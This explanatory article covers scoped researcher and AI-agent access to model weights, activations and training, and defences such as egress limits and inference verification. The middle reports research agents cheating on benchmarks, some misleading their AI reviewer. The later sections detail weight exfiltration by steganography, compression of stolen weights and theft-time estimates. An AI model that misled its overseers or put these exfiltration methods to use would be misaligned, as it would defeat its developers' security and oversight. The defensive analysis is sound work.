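# Scoped access to model weights, activations and training infrastructure

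## Models, researchers and grants of access

Scoped access means giving a researcher limited use of an AI model without handing over the model itself, such as the right, for a set time, to read certain internal numbers or run one training job. A language model's most valuable component is its weights, a file of learned numbers. Anyone who holds that file can run the model anywhere and retrain it for any purpose, so AI companies guard it. Yet much of the research on how models work, and on how to make them safer or more capable, involves the weights or something computed from them. A company has to decide which pieces of access it can grant separately, how tightly it can limit each, and whether it can revoke them. These decisions depend heavily on the arithmetic inside the model, because a researcher may be able to use one permitted piece to work out another.

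### One input, followed through a model

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, continues a prompt such as "The capital of France is" one token at a time. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Software splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a learned vector for each one in a table called the embedding matrix. The vector for "is" becomes the start of the residual stream at that position, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model whose residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide and passes through 32 layers.

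Each layer makes two additions to the stream. With some detail removed, they look like this in the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*:

x′ = x + Attention(streams at this and all earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + FFN(x′)

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head compares the current position with itself and every earlier one, and turns the comparisons into proportions that add up to one. It then multiplies the streams at those positions by learned matrices, mixes the results in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the current position's stream. This is how the position of "is" gets information about "France". The feed-forward network (FFN) works on one position at a time. It multiplies x′ by a learned matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies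 by a second learned matrix, and adds the result to the stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final stream, x, by one more learned matrix, U, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, xU, are called logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so a token whose logit is three higher than another's is about twenty times as probable. A sampling algorithm picks a token, perhaps "Paris", and adds it to the prompt, and the cycle repeats.

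The weights are the model's learned matrices, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Activations are the values the model computes from a particular prompt, including the residual stream at each layer, the attention shares and the numbers inside the feed-forward network. The residual stream is especially useful to read because components in different layers interact through it, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains, so a researcher can study a direction found there across the whole model. Because no position can attend to later ones, only the last position can draw on the entire prompt, and reading its vector is often enough to start with.

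Computing gradients requires choosing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. For this prompt, it might be the negative logarithm of the probability of "Paris". An algorithm called backpropagation works back from the loss through the layers and computes how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. In training, an optimiser then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. But a researcher may want to see the gradients without updating the weights, and Bucknall and Trager (2023) list this as a separate form of access in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. Ferrando and colleagues also describe taking gradients with respect to the input to estimate how sensitive a prediction is to each token of the prompt.

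Training also produces checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at one moment, often with the optimiser's state so that training can resume. A long run produces many checkpoints, and the later ones are usable models. An adapter is a much smaller set of weights that modifies a base model. The common method, LoRA, keeps an original weight matrix fixed and learns two thin matrices whose product the software adds to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds about 16.8 million weights, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. An adapter does nothing useful without the base model it was trained on, so a company can let a researcher train one without moving the base weights.

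### What a grant contains

A grant gives one holder a permission with a scope and a lifetime. The scope has three parts: the unit of access (the smallest thing the system can grant or refuse separately), the operation, and the amount. Four operations cover most research. Reading returns numbers to the holder. Modifying changes numbers inside the model, for instance by adding a vector to the residual stream halfway through a computation. Training changes weights or an adapter using data and a loss. Running executes the model, or the holder's own code beside it.

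Two invented grants show how the parts fit together.

| Part | A reading grant | A training grant |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | One named researcher | One AI agent, for one task |
| Unit | Residual stream after layer 20 | One adapter on one model |
| Operation | Read | Train |
| Amount | One million token positions | 2,000 training steps |
| Lifetime | Until Friday evening | Until the job ends |

The amount of data covered by a reading grant matters, though it is easy to leave out. At Gaperon's dimensions, with two bytes per number, one million positions of the residual stream take up about 8 gigabytes. A model of that shape has seven or eight billion weights, which take up roughly 15 gigabytes. The reading grant therefore lets out about half as much data as the entire model contains. That data need not include any weights, but a guard that measures only the volume of traffic could not tell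 activations from weights.

The broader idea is called structured access. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) presents it as an alternative to releasing AI systems openly. The developer constructs "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user" by technical and often bureaucratic means. This control is meant to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and to stop the user from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. Shevlane was writing about deployment, and Bucknall and Trager applied the idea to outside researchers. They sorted the forms of access into a taxonomy that separates inspecting a model from modifying it, and proposed aiming for "minimal sufficient access", meaning as much as the work needs and no more.

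That aim is hard to meet because someone has to know what access an experiment needs before it runs, and exploratory research often changes direction after the first result. If grants are too narrow, researchers either drop the project or keep asking for extensions until approvals become a formality.

### The usual starting point

Much research inside AI companies has begun with far looser access. A researcher writes a script and sends it to machines that hold the model, where it loads the weights into memory and runs whatever computations the researcher has written. In October 2025, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated that 90% of frontier-company researchers whose work involves fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) work this way. Shlegeris called this an informed guess. It is not based on a published survey, and companies may have changed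 their systems since.

As a grant, this arrangement specifies little beyond its holder. It covers the whole model and all four operations, sets no limit on amount, and may last as long as the holder's employment. A script that can load weights for fine-tuning can also save a copy to disk. The copy is large, but machine-learning research routinely produces large files, and a patient thief could move it out in fragments. The same script could train the model for a harmful purpose and run the result without logging its outputs. This access also exposes the model's design, or architecture, which a company may want to keep secret for commercial reasons.

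Most researchers presumably do none of this, but an honest fine-tuning experiment uses the same permission a theft would. Two remedies split up that permission. Weight enclaves are isolated parts of a network where only approved code runs. Training interfaces, such as Thinking Machines' Tinker, let a researcher direct the training from another computer.

### Researchers that are AI systems

Until recently "the holder" could only mean a person, but it now often means a research agent, an AI system that plans and runs machine-learning experiments with its own tools and credentials. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of September 2026, Anthropic proposes to track how much of AI research and development is done by AI. A Reuters story on the post, carried by KSL as *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports the company's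 estimate that its model Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from about 1% earlier in the year. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, and Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the measured work.

The 26% is Anthropic's estimate of its own operations, on a scale that the nonprofit Epoch AI developed. Epoch AI divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. It presents the list as a first attempt, and a different list could give a different percentage.

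Outside evidence supports the same conclusion but doesn't settle the size of the effect. The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks.

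For access control, the number of agents matters more than the exact percentage. According to KSL, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out. It made more than a billion of these screening decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. This count does not measure how many harmful actions the screen let through or how many harmless ones it stopped.

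In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out that AI systems meant to automate AI research will need extensive access to code, training infrastructure and computing power. They treat human insiders and misbehaving AI systems as parallel threats, since either could copy the weights, sabotage research or use a model to cause a catastrophe. They also note that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to protect against insider threats, including exfiltration and sabotage by models.

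The comparison between AI agents and employees is useful but limited. An employee who steals weights risks dismissal and prosecution, and it is doubtful that either prospect would deter an AI agent. Unlike an employee, a model may be running as thousands of agents, so a company has to decide whether a grant belongs to the model, to a single running copy or to a task. An agent may even be running on the weights it has permission to study. Agents are easier to deal with in one respect, because a company can delete an agent's working memory when the task ends, which it cannot do with a person. This only helps if the agent has not written its findings down somewhere else.

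### Three tests for a unit of access

Delaney and colleagues break each threat into means, motive and opportunity. Scoped grants of access limit opportunity. They are most valuable when nobody can be sure about motive, which is normal with a large staff and may always be the case with AI agents. That suggests testing whether a machine can enforce a grant's boundary without judging anyone's intentions (the **enforcement test**). A program can check that a request concerns layer 20, comes from a particular account and stays under one million positions, but it cannot mechanically check that the request serves "safety research only". Rules about purpose may still be worth having, but they rely on a human or AI reviewer, whom a clever grant holder can deceive.

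A machine may perfectly enforce a boundary that is in the wrong place. The **leak test** is therefore whether there is a limit to what the holder can learn or carry away through the permitted channel. The names of the units do not reliably show whether such a limit exists. Since logits = xU, the gradient of the logit for "Paris" with respect to the final stream x is the column of U for "Paris". A holder permitted to request such gradients for any token could copy the whole matrix, column by column, and would then hold raw weights under a grant that mentions only gradients.

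A cap on outgoing data limits how much information can leave, so 15 gigabytes of incompressible weights cannot pass through a channel that allows only one. The cap does not protect secrets short enough to fit in a sentence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern was a few passages of text, which no cap on data volume would have caught.

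The same assessment illustrates the **withdrawal test**, which is whether the holder's power to act ends when the grant does. The evaluators' 11 weeks are over, but they still know what they read. An agreement about publication now protects Anthropic, and an expiry date on the original access adds nothing to that protection. Time limits work well on permissions that the holder must exercise through the company's machines. For example, cancelling a credential stops a researcher who can only send prompts to a hosted model from sending more. If the researcher has downloaded a checkpoint, cancellation prevents another download, but the existing copy still works. Many grants fall between these cases because the holder loses the interface but keeps material obtained through it, such as a file of activations, a trained adapter or a list of test questions. For those grants, the expiry date determines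 only when collection stops, and the company has to consider separately how long the collected material stays useful.

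## Which research needs which kind of access

A company that wants to grant as little access as possible has to know the minimum each kind of research needs. Bucknall and Trager tried to find this out in 2023 by counting the kinds of access used in published papers and interviewing researchers. The models they asked about are long out of date, but later proposals still draw on their work.

### The 2023 survey

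Their taxonomy has five categories and 19 forms of access.

| Category | Forms of access |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Sending prompts automatically and collecting the answers; seeing logits and probabilities; choosing the sampling algorithm |
| Fine-tuning | Training on example answers; training with a loss the researcher writes; reinforcement learning, which trains on a reward |
| Inspecting | Weights; activations and attention; gradients; embeddings and the residual stream; the researcher's own calculation on any of these |
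| Modifying | Weights; activations and attention; embeddings and the residual stream; the researcher's own calculation, which changes values as the model runs |
| Background information | Training data; snapshots from different stages of training; families of related models; facts about architecture and training |

A researcher can modify a model without inspecting it. In an ablation, for example, the researcher sets part of the model to zero and observes how the answers change, without seeing the original values. Inspecting a model doesn't always require seeing its values either. The host can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the model's activations, and return only the result. Some kinds of access can also be full or limited. Access to training data, for example, can mean the whole dataset or a limited number of queries that each check whether a given string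 is in it.

For the count, Bucknall and Trager began with safety-related papers published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture. They kept 30 of these and added 36 relevant papers that cited them. Of the 66 papers, 25 were on interpretability (how a model works inside), 19 on alignment (making a model behave as its users want), 15 on evaluation, and 7 on robustness to attacks and unfamiliar inputs.

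In 32 of the 66 papers, the researchers studied a model that they or their organisation had built. Another 22 papers used openly released models, 6 used a model behind an application programming interface (API), and 6 used a mix of these. Company researchers relied on in-house models in 26 of their 37 papers, while academics used either open models or an API in 15 of their 18. Five evaluation papers relied on an API alone, but no alignment or interpretability paper did. Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning. Most of the inspection and modification of model internals was in interpretability papers, and it involved activations slightly more often than other internal values.

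These figures show the access researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Somebody with a whole model on a company server has no reason to use less of it. The count also misses any project that researchers dropped for lack of access.

In the 12 interviews, seven researchers, all based mainly in universities, said that the available access often decided which projects they took on. Eight interviewees complained that companies disclosed too little about their models. Bucknall and Trager give the example of an author who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had probably never had that training. Seven interviewees brought up abilities that appear only in large models, which outsiders could reach only through an API. People who tested behaviour could still do useful work with prompts and answers, although a doctoral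 student pointed out that collecting enough samples for statistical significance could get expensive. Interpretability needed the most access, and one interviewee said it required "full code access to the model in some complicated way".

Bucknall and Trager concluded that interpretability needs the most access, to weights as well as activations, and that many evaluations need only sampling, preferably with some fine-tuning. Alignment and robustness research depend heavily on fine-tuning. The research API they recommended would offer logits, a choice of sampling algorithms, fine-tuning, model families, stable versions and more background information. They left out model internals because they considered the internals too sensitive and the methods that use them too immature, so interpretability would have gained the least from the API.

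### What has changed since

Open models have improved enough that a university researcher who wants to study the inside of a competent model can now download one. In 2023, one interviewee found that an open model with 20 billion weights struggled to keep track of what *x* and *y* stood for, and wondered whether it was worth studying how a model does something it can barely do. In 2026, *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, by Hu, Tang and colleagues, tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about nine billion weights, on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, and it got 97.7% of them right.

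Bucknall and Trager also expected that sampling might not be enough for future evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) make that case for outside evaluators in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Sampling can show that a model has a dangerous ability, for example if it plans a working cyberattack when asked. But if the model refuses or fails, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the ability or would show it with a better prompt or a little fine-tuning.

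One proposal defines three levels of access for evaluators. At the first, evaluators can only send prompts, but they can send them to checkpoints and to a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, as well as to the commercial product. They can also read the model's written reasoning and turn off the safety filters. The second level adds fine-tuning on any data, control of the sampling algorithm, the log-probabilities of output tokens, and the filters' responses. The third adds fine-tuning with a custom loss and full access to activations, gradients, logits, and the filters themselves. Evaluators get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and more at the third. The proposal doesn't list a copy of the model's weights at any level.

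Charnock and colleagues believe that the levels match three standards in the European Union's Code of Practice, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. They relied on public information and their own reading of the Code, and acknowledge that others may read it differently. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week, which falls short of even the first level. The case for the third level comes from open models, where access to internals has exposed harmful behaviour that prompting missed. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted this level of access on a closed model.

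The levels are coarse for a company that grants access piece by piece. An evaluator who wants to read activations at one layer needs the third level, which also includes gradients and custom losses. Charnock and colleagues do let companies mix levels and choose individual items from the underlying list, which is probably the better way to use it.

### Research inside companies

Outside evaluators mostly test existing models, while much company research goes into making the next one. In Redwood Research's October 2025 post *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, Buck Shlegeris sorted the company research by the access it needs. He wrote that a training interface like Tinker could support work on new training environments, studies of how training affects a model's personality, and most research on reinforcement-learning algorithms.

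Other projects need closer access, but not to a dangerous model. Pre-training research mostly experiments on small models. Performance engineers, who make models run faster, can usually work on an early checkpoint that isn't yet very capable. Shlegeris also included in this group research on new optimisers and, with a "maybe", quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits to save memory. Quantisation is uncertain because testing it on the final model may be important. The main exception is interpretability, which needs close access to the most capable models.

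From this, Shlegeris concluded that the majority of company research, perhaps the vast majority, might be possible without direct access to the weights of powerful models. The claim is limited to powerful models, so pre-training researchers and performance engineers would still have raw weights, but only of models that would do less harm if stolen. Shlegeris defined dangerous weights as those of models more capable than any available at the time, so a company applying the idea now would have to decide for itself which models count as dangerous.

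The breakdown is one informed outsider's judgement and isn't based on a count of projects. Shlegeris admitted learning only from Tinker's release that such a flexible interface was possible, which many company staff already knew. Such an interface may also be slower than direct access because training through it requires several trips across a network, although a server that batches many users' requests could make up the time. If it is slower, researchers in a hurry will keep asking for the weights.

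Interpretability, which accounted for 25 of the 66 papers in the 2023 sample, is a large exception within safety research, though much of it may not need weights either. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said that "all the techniques are based on activations", and software such as NNsight can already run a researcher's code on the activations of a remote model. Most research could therefore plausibly be done without the raw weights of a powerful model, provided the company builds interfaces for both activations and training. Some of the engineers who build and repair those interfaces would presumably still need access to the machines that hold the weights. Shlegeris argued that the change would be worthwhile even if 10% of researchers kept direct access, because a company could concentrate its attention on them.

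### Editing weights in a restricted environment

Some research is about the weights themselves. In weight-space programming, an AI agent reads a model's weights, works out what is going wrong and writes in new values without any training. In November 2026, Hu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra do this with Qwen3.5-9B and the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B.

The agent worked in a Python session with no internet connection and no GPU. It could read every weight in the model files but could not overwrite them, so it saved its edits in a separate folder. The environment disabled gradients. To run the model, the agent had to send a request to another machine, and it was limited to 50 requests per search. Each request could either generate up to 512 answers or run the model on up to 1,024 texts and return the probability it gave each token. Both kinds of request could also return activations from layers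 the agent chose. The save command rejected any change to the embedding and output matrices, and any edit that only multiplied a whole matrix by a constant.

Both models are public, so these limits only had to keep the experiment valid. They would protect a secret model poorly, because read-only files prevent tampering but not copying. The agent was also told not to simulate the model in the Python session, but it had all the weights and the usual machine-learning software, so nothing in the setup prevented it from doing so.

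The smaller model's main trouble with mathematics was that it seldom finished. On the first 128 practice questions it got 19 answers right and hit the length limit 111 times. The agent followed the problem to the feed-forward network in layer 23, whose last matrix, W, multiplies a vector of activations, a. It then built a vector u from the model's own embeddings, pointing away from words of progress ("Therefore", "So", "Next") and towards words of doubt ("Wait", "However", "Maybe"). Subtracting u from column 507 of W gives a new matrix, W′, with the output

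W′a = Wa − a₅₀₇u

where a₅₀₇ is the activation that column 507 multiplies. When that activation is large and positive, the edit pushes the model away from doubt.

The edit changed 1,023 stored numbers, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 8.35% to 37.80%. Controls on 48 practice questions suggest that the direction of the edit mattered. The original model got 6 right and the edited model got 20. With a random vector of the same length, the model got 10 right, and with a half-strength push in the opposite direction, it got none.

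Other searches went less well. Two fresh attempts at the same task gained 5.00 and 27.30 percentage points. On the 9B model, no edit gained more than 3.03 points on unseen questions from the benchmark it was made for. In six of the 16 searches across both models, the agent kept the original weights because it could not confirm an improvement. Hu and colleagues suggest that stronger models have less room to improve, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the 9B model started at about 35% on a medical test and the agent found no edit there that held up.

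The equation also shows that a researcher could have tested this edit without permission to change weights. Subtracting a₅₀₇u from the layer's output while the model runs has the same effect, apart from rounding. This requires reading one activation and modifying the residual stream in one place. Computing u required only the embeddings of 13 words and a set of scaling factors. Access limited to these parts would have been enough to repeat the discovery but probably not to make it, because the agent identified them only by searching much more widely, and an earlier edit to column 40 of the same matrix had made the model worse.

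### Small open models as stand-ins

If small open models can stand in for powerful ones, researchers can have full access without risking anything secret. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how far small models can do this. Their research agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures in models with roughly two to seven billion weights. The failures included deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

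Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, writing training programs and sharing results. Each program could train the small model by almost any method for about 30 minutes on one GPU and returned the finished weights, so it had complete access to the model. A separate evaluator scored the result, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing one further benchmark for each failure.

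The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers, though the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

Some of the experiment's rules needed a reviewer, so another instance of Claude read each program to check that the agent had not used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. A later review of 1,601 attempts confirmed cheating in 39, and in eight of those the agent had tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method.

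A model 4.7 times the size of these is still small compared with the best commercial ones. Chen and colleagues also ran agents on open models with 32 and 72 billion weights and reduced all ten failures together. But those agents worked on the larger models directly, so the runs don't test whether a small model can replace a large one. Some failures may not appear in small models, or may appear only when a model works as an agent for days. Small models also have defects of their own. One repair raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's mathematics score by 29 points, but no repair to the 9B model produced a comparable gain.

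In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and tried to align an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. It could only create training data, a restriction Chen and colleagues chose to keep the trials cheap and fast. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set of about 2,400 examples brought the checkpoint to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent had been optimising for the same kind of audit used for scoring, which probably inflates its result, and the checkpoint had already had some alignment training. Still, an agent that only supplied data and saw how the trained model behaved did useful alignment work on a frontier model.

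Small models therefore look most useful for developing a method, with a final test on the model the method is meant for. For a training method, researchers can run that test through an interface.

In the table below, "measured" means that researchers did this kind of work with the access listed. That proves the access was enough, but narrower access might also have worked for everything except plain sampling. "Judgement" means that the entry is based on an expert's opinion or on an inference from work done with wider access.

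| Research | Least access it seems to need | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Testing how a model behaves | Sampling | Measured: Bucknall and Trager found five evaluation papers that used only an API |
| Ruling out dangerous abilities | Sampling without safety filters, log-probabilities and fine-tuning; activations and gradients for more confidence | Judgement: Charnock and colleagues |
| Creating alignment training data | Submitting data and testing the trained model | Measured: Chen and colleagues, on one early checkpoint |
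| Inventing alignment training methods | Full access to small open models, then a training interface for the final test | Measured for small models by Chen and colleagues; judgement for the interface |
| Reinforcement-learning algorithms and environments | A training interface | Judgement: Redwood Research |
| Robustness | Fine-tuning, logits and gradients | Judgement: Bucknall and Trager, from seven papers |
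| Interpretability based on activations | Reading and modifying activations at chosen layers | Judgement: 23 of the 25 papers in the 2023 count used only in-house or open models |
| Finding edits to weights | Readable weights, sampling and activations | Measured: Hu and colleagues, on small open models |
| Pre-training | Weights of small models | Judgement: Redwood Research |
| Performance engineering | Weights of an early checkpoint | Judgement: Redwood Research |
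| Quantisation | Possibly the final weights | Judgement: Redwood Research |

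## Raw weights: volume limits and the problem of copies

A few kinds of research, such as quantisation, may need the raw weights of a finished model. If a company lets a researcher read the file for a week, the credential then expires, but any copy the researcher has made will still work. The company can't disable that copy because it runs on the researcher's own machines without contacting the company.

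A program with read-only access to the weights can still copy them, because reading a file loads its contents into memory, and the program can then write them to any storage available to it.

Encryption offers partial protection. The company can hand out an encrypted file, keep the key in a central system and withdraw the key when the grant ends. But the researcher's program has to decrypt the weights to use them, and it can then save them in readable form. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using processors that decrypt data only inside protected hardware. The research organisation RAND (2024) found that the experts it interviewed overwhelmingly agreed this was the right next step for protecting weights, though the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024.

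RAND knew of one leading model, and possibly a second, whose weights had leaked and could not be recovered, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million.

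A company may be able to trace a copy of its weights, even though it can't recall it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested a forensic watermark, a faint signal spread across the weights of one layer that held 128 bits recording when and where that copy originated. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one GPU, and they could still read it without error after further training on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test whether a thief who knew about the watermark could remove it. A company could presumably mark the copy used for each grant differently, so that it could trace a leaked file to the grant it came from.

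### Who can reach the weights

A company can't undo a copy, so most protection has to come before anyone makes one. RAND proposed five security levels, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the top-priority operations of the most capable states. At the second level, a company keeps all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. At the third, which guards against insiders, authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. RAND considered this practical because most work with weights doesn't require flexible read access to the whole file.

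RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to roughly the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Better interfaces would ease the disagreement by letting more people work with a model without being able to copy it.

In May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls it had put in place for the release of Claude Opus 4. Access to the weights required a second person's approval, and according to Anthropic's fuller report, access timed out automatically. The timeout makes monitoring easier, and the second approval makes it less likely that one compromised account will expose the weights. These controls reduce the opportunities for copying but don't affect copies that already exist.

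The security standard behind these controls covered "basic" insider risk, from employees with no access to systems that process the weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defined as people with lasting access to those systems or the ability to request temporary access. Theft by anyone who could hold a grant therefore fell outside the standard. Anthropic committed to strengthening these protections for higher security levels and may have done so since.

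### Limiting what can leave

The size of model weights helps the defender. A frontier model can take up a terabyte or more, compared with a few kilobytes for a typical answer. An egress limit uses this difference by capping how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the connection can carry only one gigabyte a day, even an intruder with full control of the machines behind it would need at least 1,000 days to send out a terabyte.

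Brown and colleagues credit Ryan Greenblatt with proposing, in 2024, strict upload limits for model servers. The argument depends on how much text a company's best model writes. By a common rule of thumb, developers train a model on about 20 tokens of text for each weight. If users wanted vastly more text from the model than it had seen in training, the company would probably do better to spend more on training. The total output should therefore not be enormously larger than the number of weights. Prompts don't count towards the limit because they enter the servers rather than leave them, and the model's private reasoning can stay on the servers.

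The company can also compress the answers by placing copies of a weaker, less sensitive model on both sides of the boundary. The weaker model predicts each answer, and the server sends only the corrections needed to turn that prediction into the stronger model's answer. If a model with 100 terabytes of weights wrote a 100,000-token book for each of eight billion people, the books would take up 1,600 terabytes at 16 bits per token, 16 times the size of the weights. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, they would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth the size of the weights.

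The scheme therefore depends heavily on compression, and 0.1 bits per token is an optimistic figure. An early experiment with small models got below one bit, but reaching 0.1 would probably require training the stronger model to write more predictably. The argument is also weaker for small models and for very heavily used ones. Upload limits also don't stop an intruder from running the model inside the data centre for harmful purposes.

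Anthropic's 2025 controls included "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". These limit the rate of outbound traffic from the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block a transfer that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. Anthropic expected to eventually set the limits low enough to make stealing the weights before detection very difficult, even for an attacker who had badly compromised its systems. Anthropic did not give the limits in its announcement. As a side benefit, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

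Hardware can enforce the cap more reliably than software, because an intruder who takes over the servers can't change the capacity of a physical link. RAND includes hardware limits in its fourth security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the fifth level, requires them around weight enclaves in case detection fails. The experts RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about the idea. Some considered output limits extremely useful and easy to reconcile with normal work, while others expected them to be ineffective and severely disruptive. Knowing how much data a company needs to send out would settle much of the disagreement, but outsiders seldom have that figure.

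### Estimating how long a theft would take

Brown and colleagues estimate the duration of a theft through a public model service. In their scenario, an attacker has taken control of a server and opened many user accounts. The server hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to those accounts, a technique called steganography. The time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where:

- M is the size of the model in bits before compression;
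- c is the fraction of that size left after compression, so 16-fold compression means c = 1/16;
- E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day;
- N is the number of accounts the attacker uses each day;
- s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

The top of the fraction is the amount the attacker has to move, and the bottom is the amount that gets out each day. Brown and colleagues chose values to suit a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, which makes M 28.8 trillion bits, or 3.6 terabytes. They assumed that the attacker controls 200,000 of 100 million daily users and can use a tenth of the output. For c they chose 1/32. The formula then gives these times:

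| What each user receives per day | Bits per user | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 12.24 million | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 242.64 million | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

The kind of output affects how long the theft takes even more than compression does. Adding a single image per user makes the theft about 50 times faster, because images take up much more space than text.

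Brown and colleagues also estimate the attacker's chance of finishing undetected. If the defender has a fixed probability p of noticing the theft each day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. With p at 0.1%, a text-only theft of the uncompressed model succeeds about 0.2% of the time, and 32-fold compression raises this to about 83%. The formula keeps p the same however much data the attacker sends each day. They acknowledge that this assumption is weak, because sending more data would probably make the attacker easier to notice.

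### How far weights can shrink

Companies commonly compress models by a factor of two or four to run them more cheaply. They can't go much further because the compressed model must still work well and run fast. But a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with additional training. Brown and colleagues tested how much more compression this allows.

Their best evidence is from Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with about 1.5 billion weights. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight, then trained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. A model with random weights given the same training scored 25.6, about what guessing would get, so the added training alone could not have produced the result.

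Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The damage also looks greater when measured by the model's average loss on ordinary web text, which rose from 3.28 to 3.69. This means the model typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability.

The larger Qwen2-7B fared worse, with its MMLU score falling from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits per weight and to 65.5 even at 3 bits. But its repair training used only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of less repair. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress, and suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold. They base that figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not run full tests of what the compressed model could do.

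The result of 16-fold compression with little loss comes from one small model, and the 32-fold figure in the theft estimates is more speculative. The reduction is also smaller if a company already stores its model at 4 bits per weight, since going from 4 bits to 1.15 makes the file only about 3.5 times smaller. Still, a company that sets its egress limit by the full file size is probably overestimating its safety.

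Brown and colleagues also tried making weights harder to compress, but this raised the compressed size by only 3 to 10%. In another defence, the company keeps changing the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that fragments stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues could undo much of this for a single layer, but found rebuilding a whole model considerably harder.

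### Running the model again to check its answers

The share of the output that can carry hidden data, s, is the term in the formula that a defender can reduce without sending users less. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed doing this by rerunning some of the model's work.

Their method relies on how software picks tokens. The sampler starts from a number called a seed, which determines a repeatable series of random numbers. In the version they tested, the sampler adds one of these numbers to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Running the same model again with the same prompt and seed should therefore produce the same tokens. An attacker might make the server write "big" to send a 1 and "large" to send a 0. Both words look natural, but if the seed leads to "large" and the user received "big",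 a second run will expose the difference.

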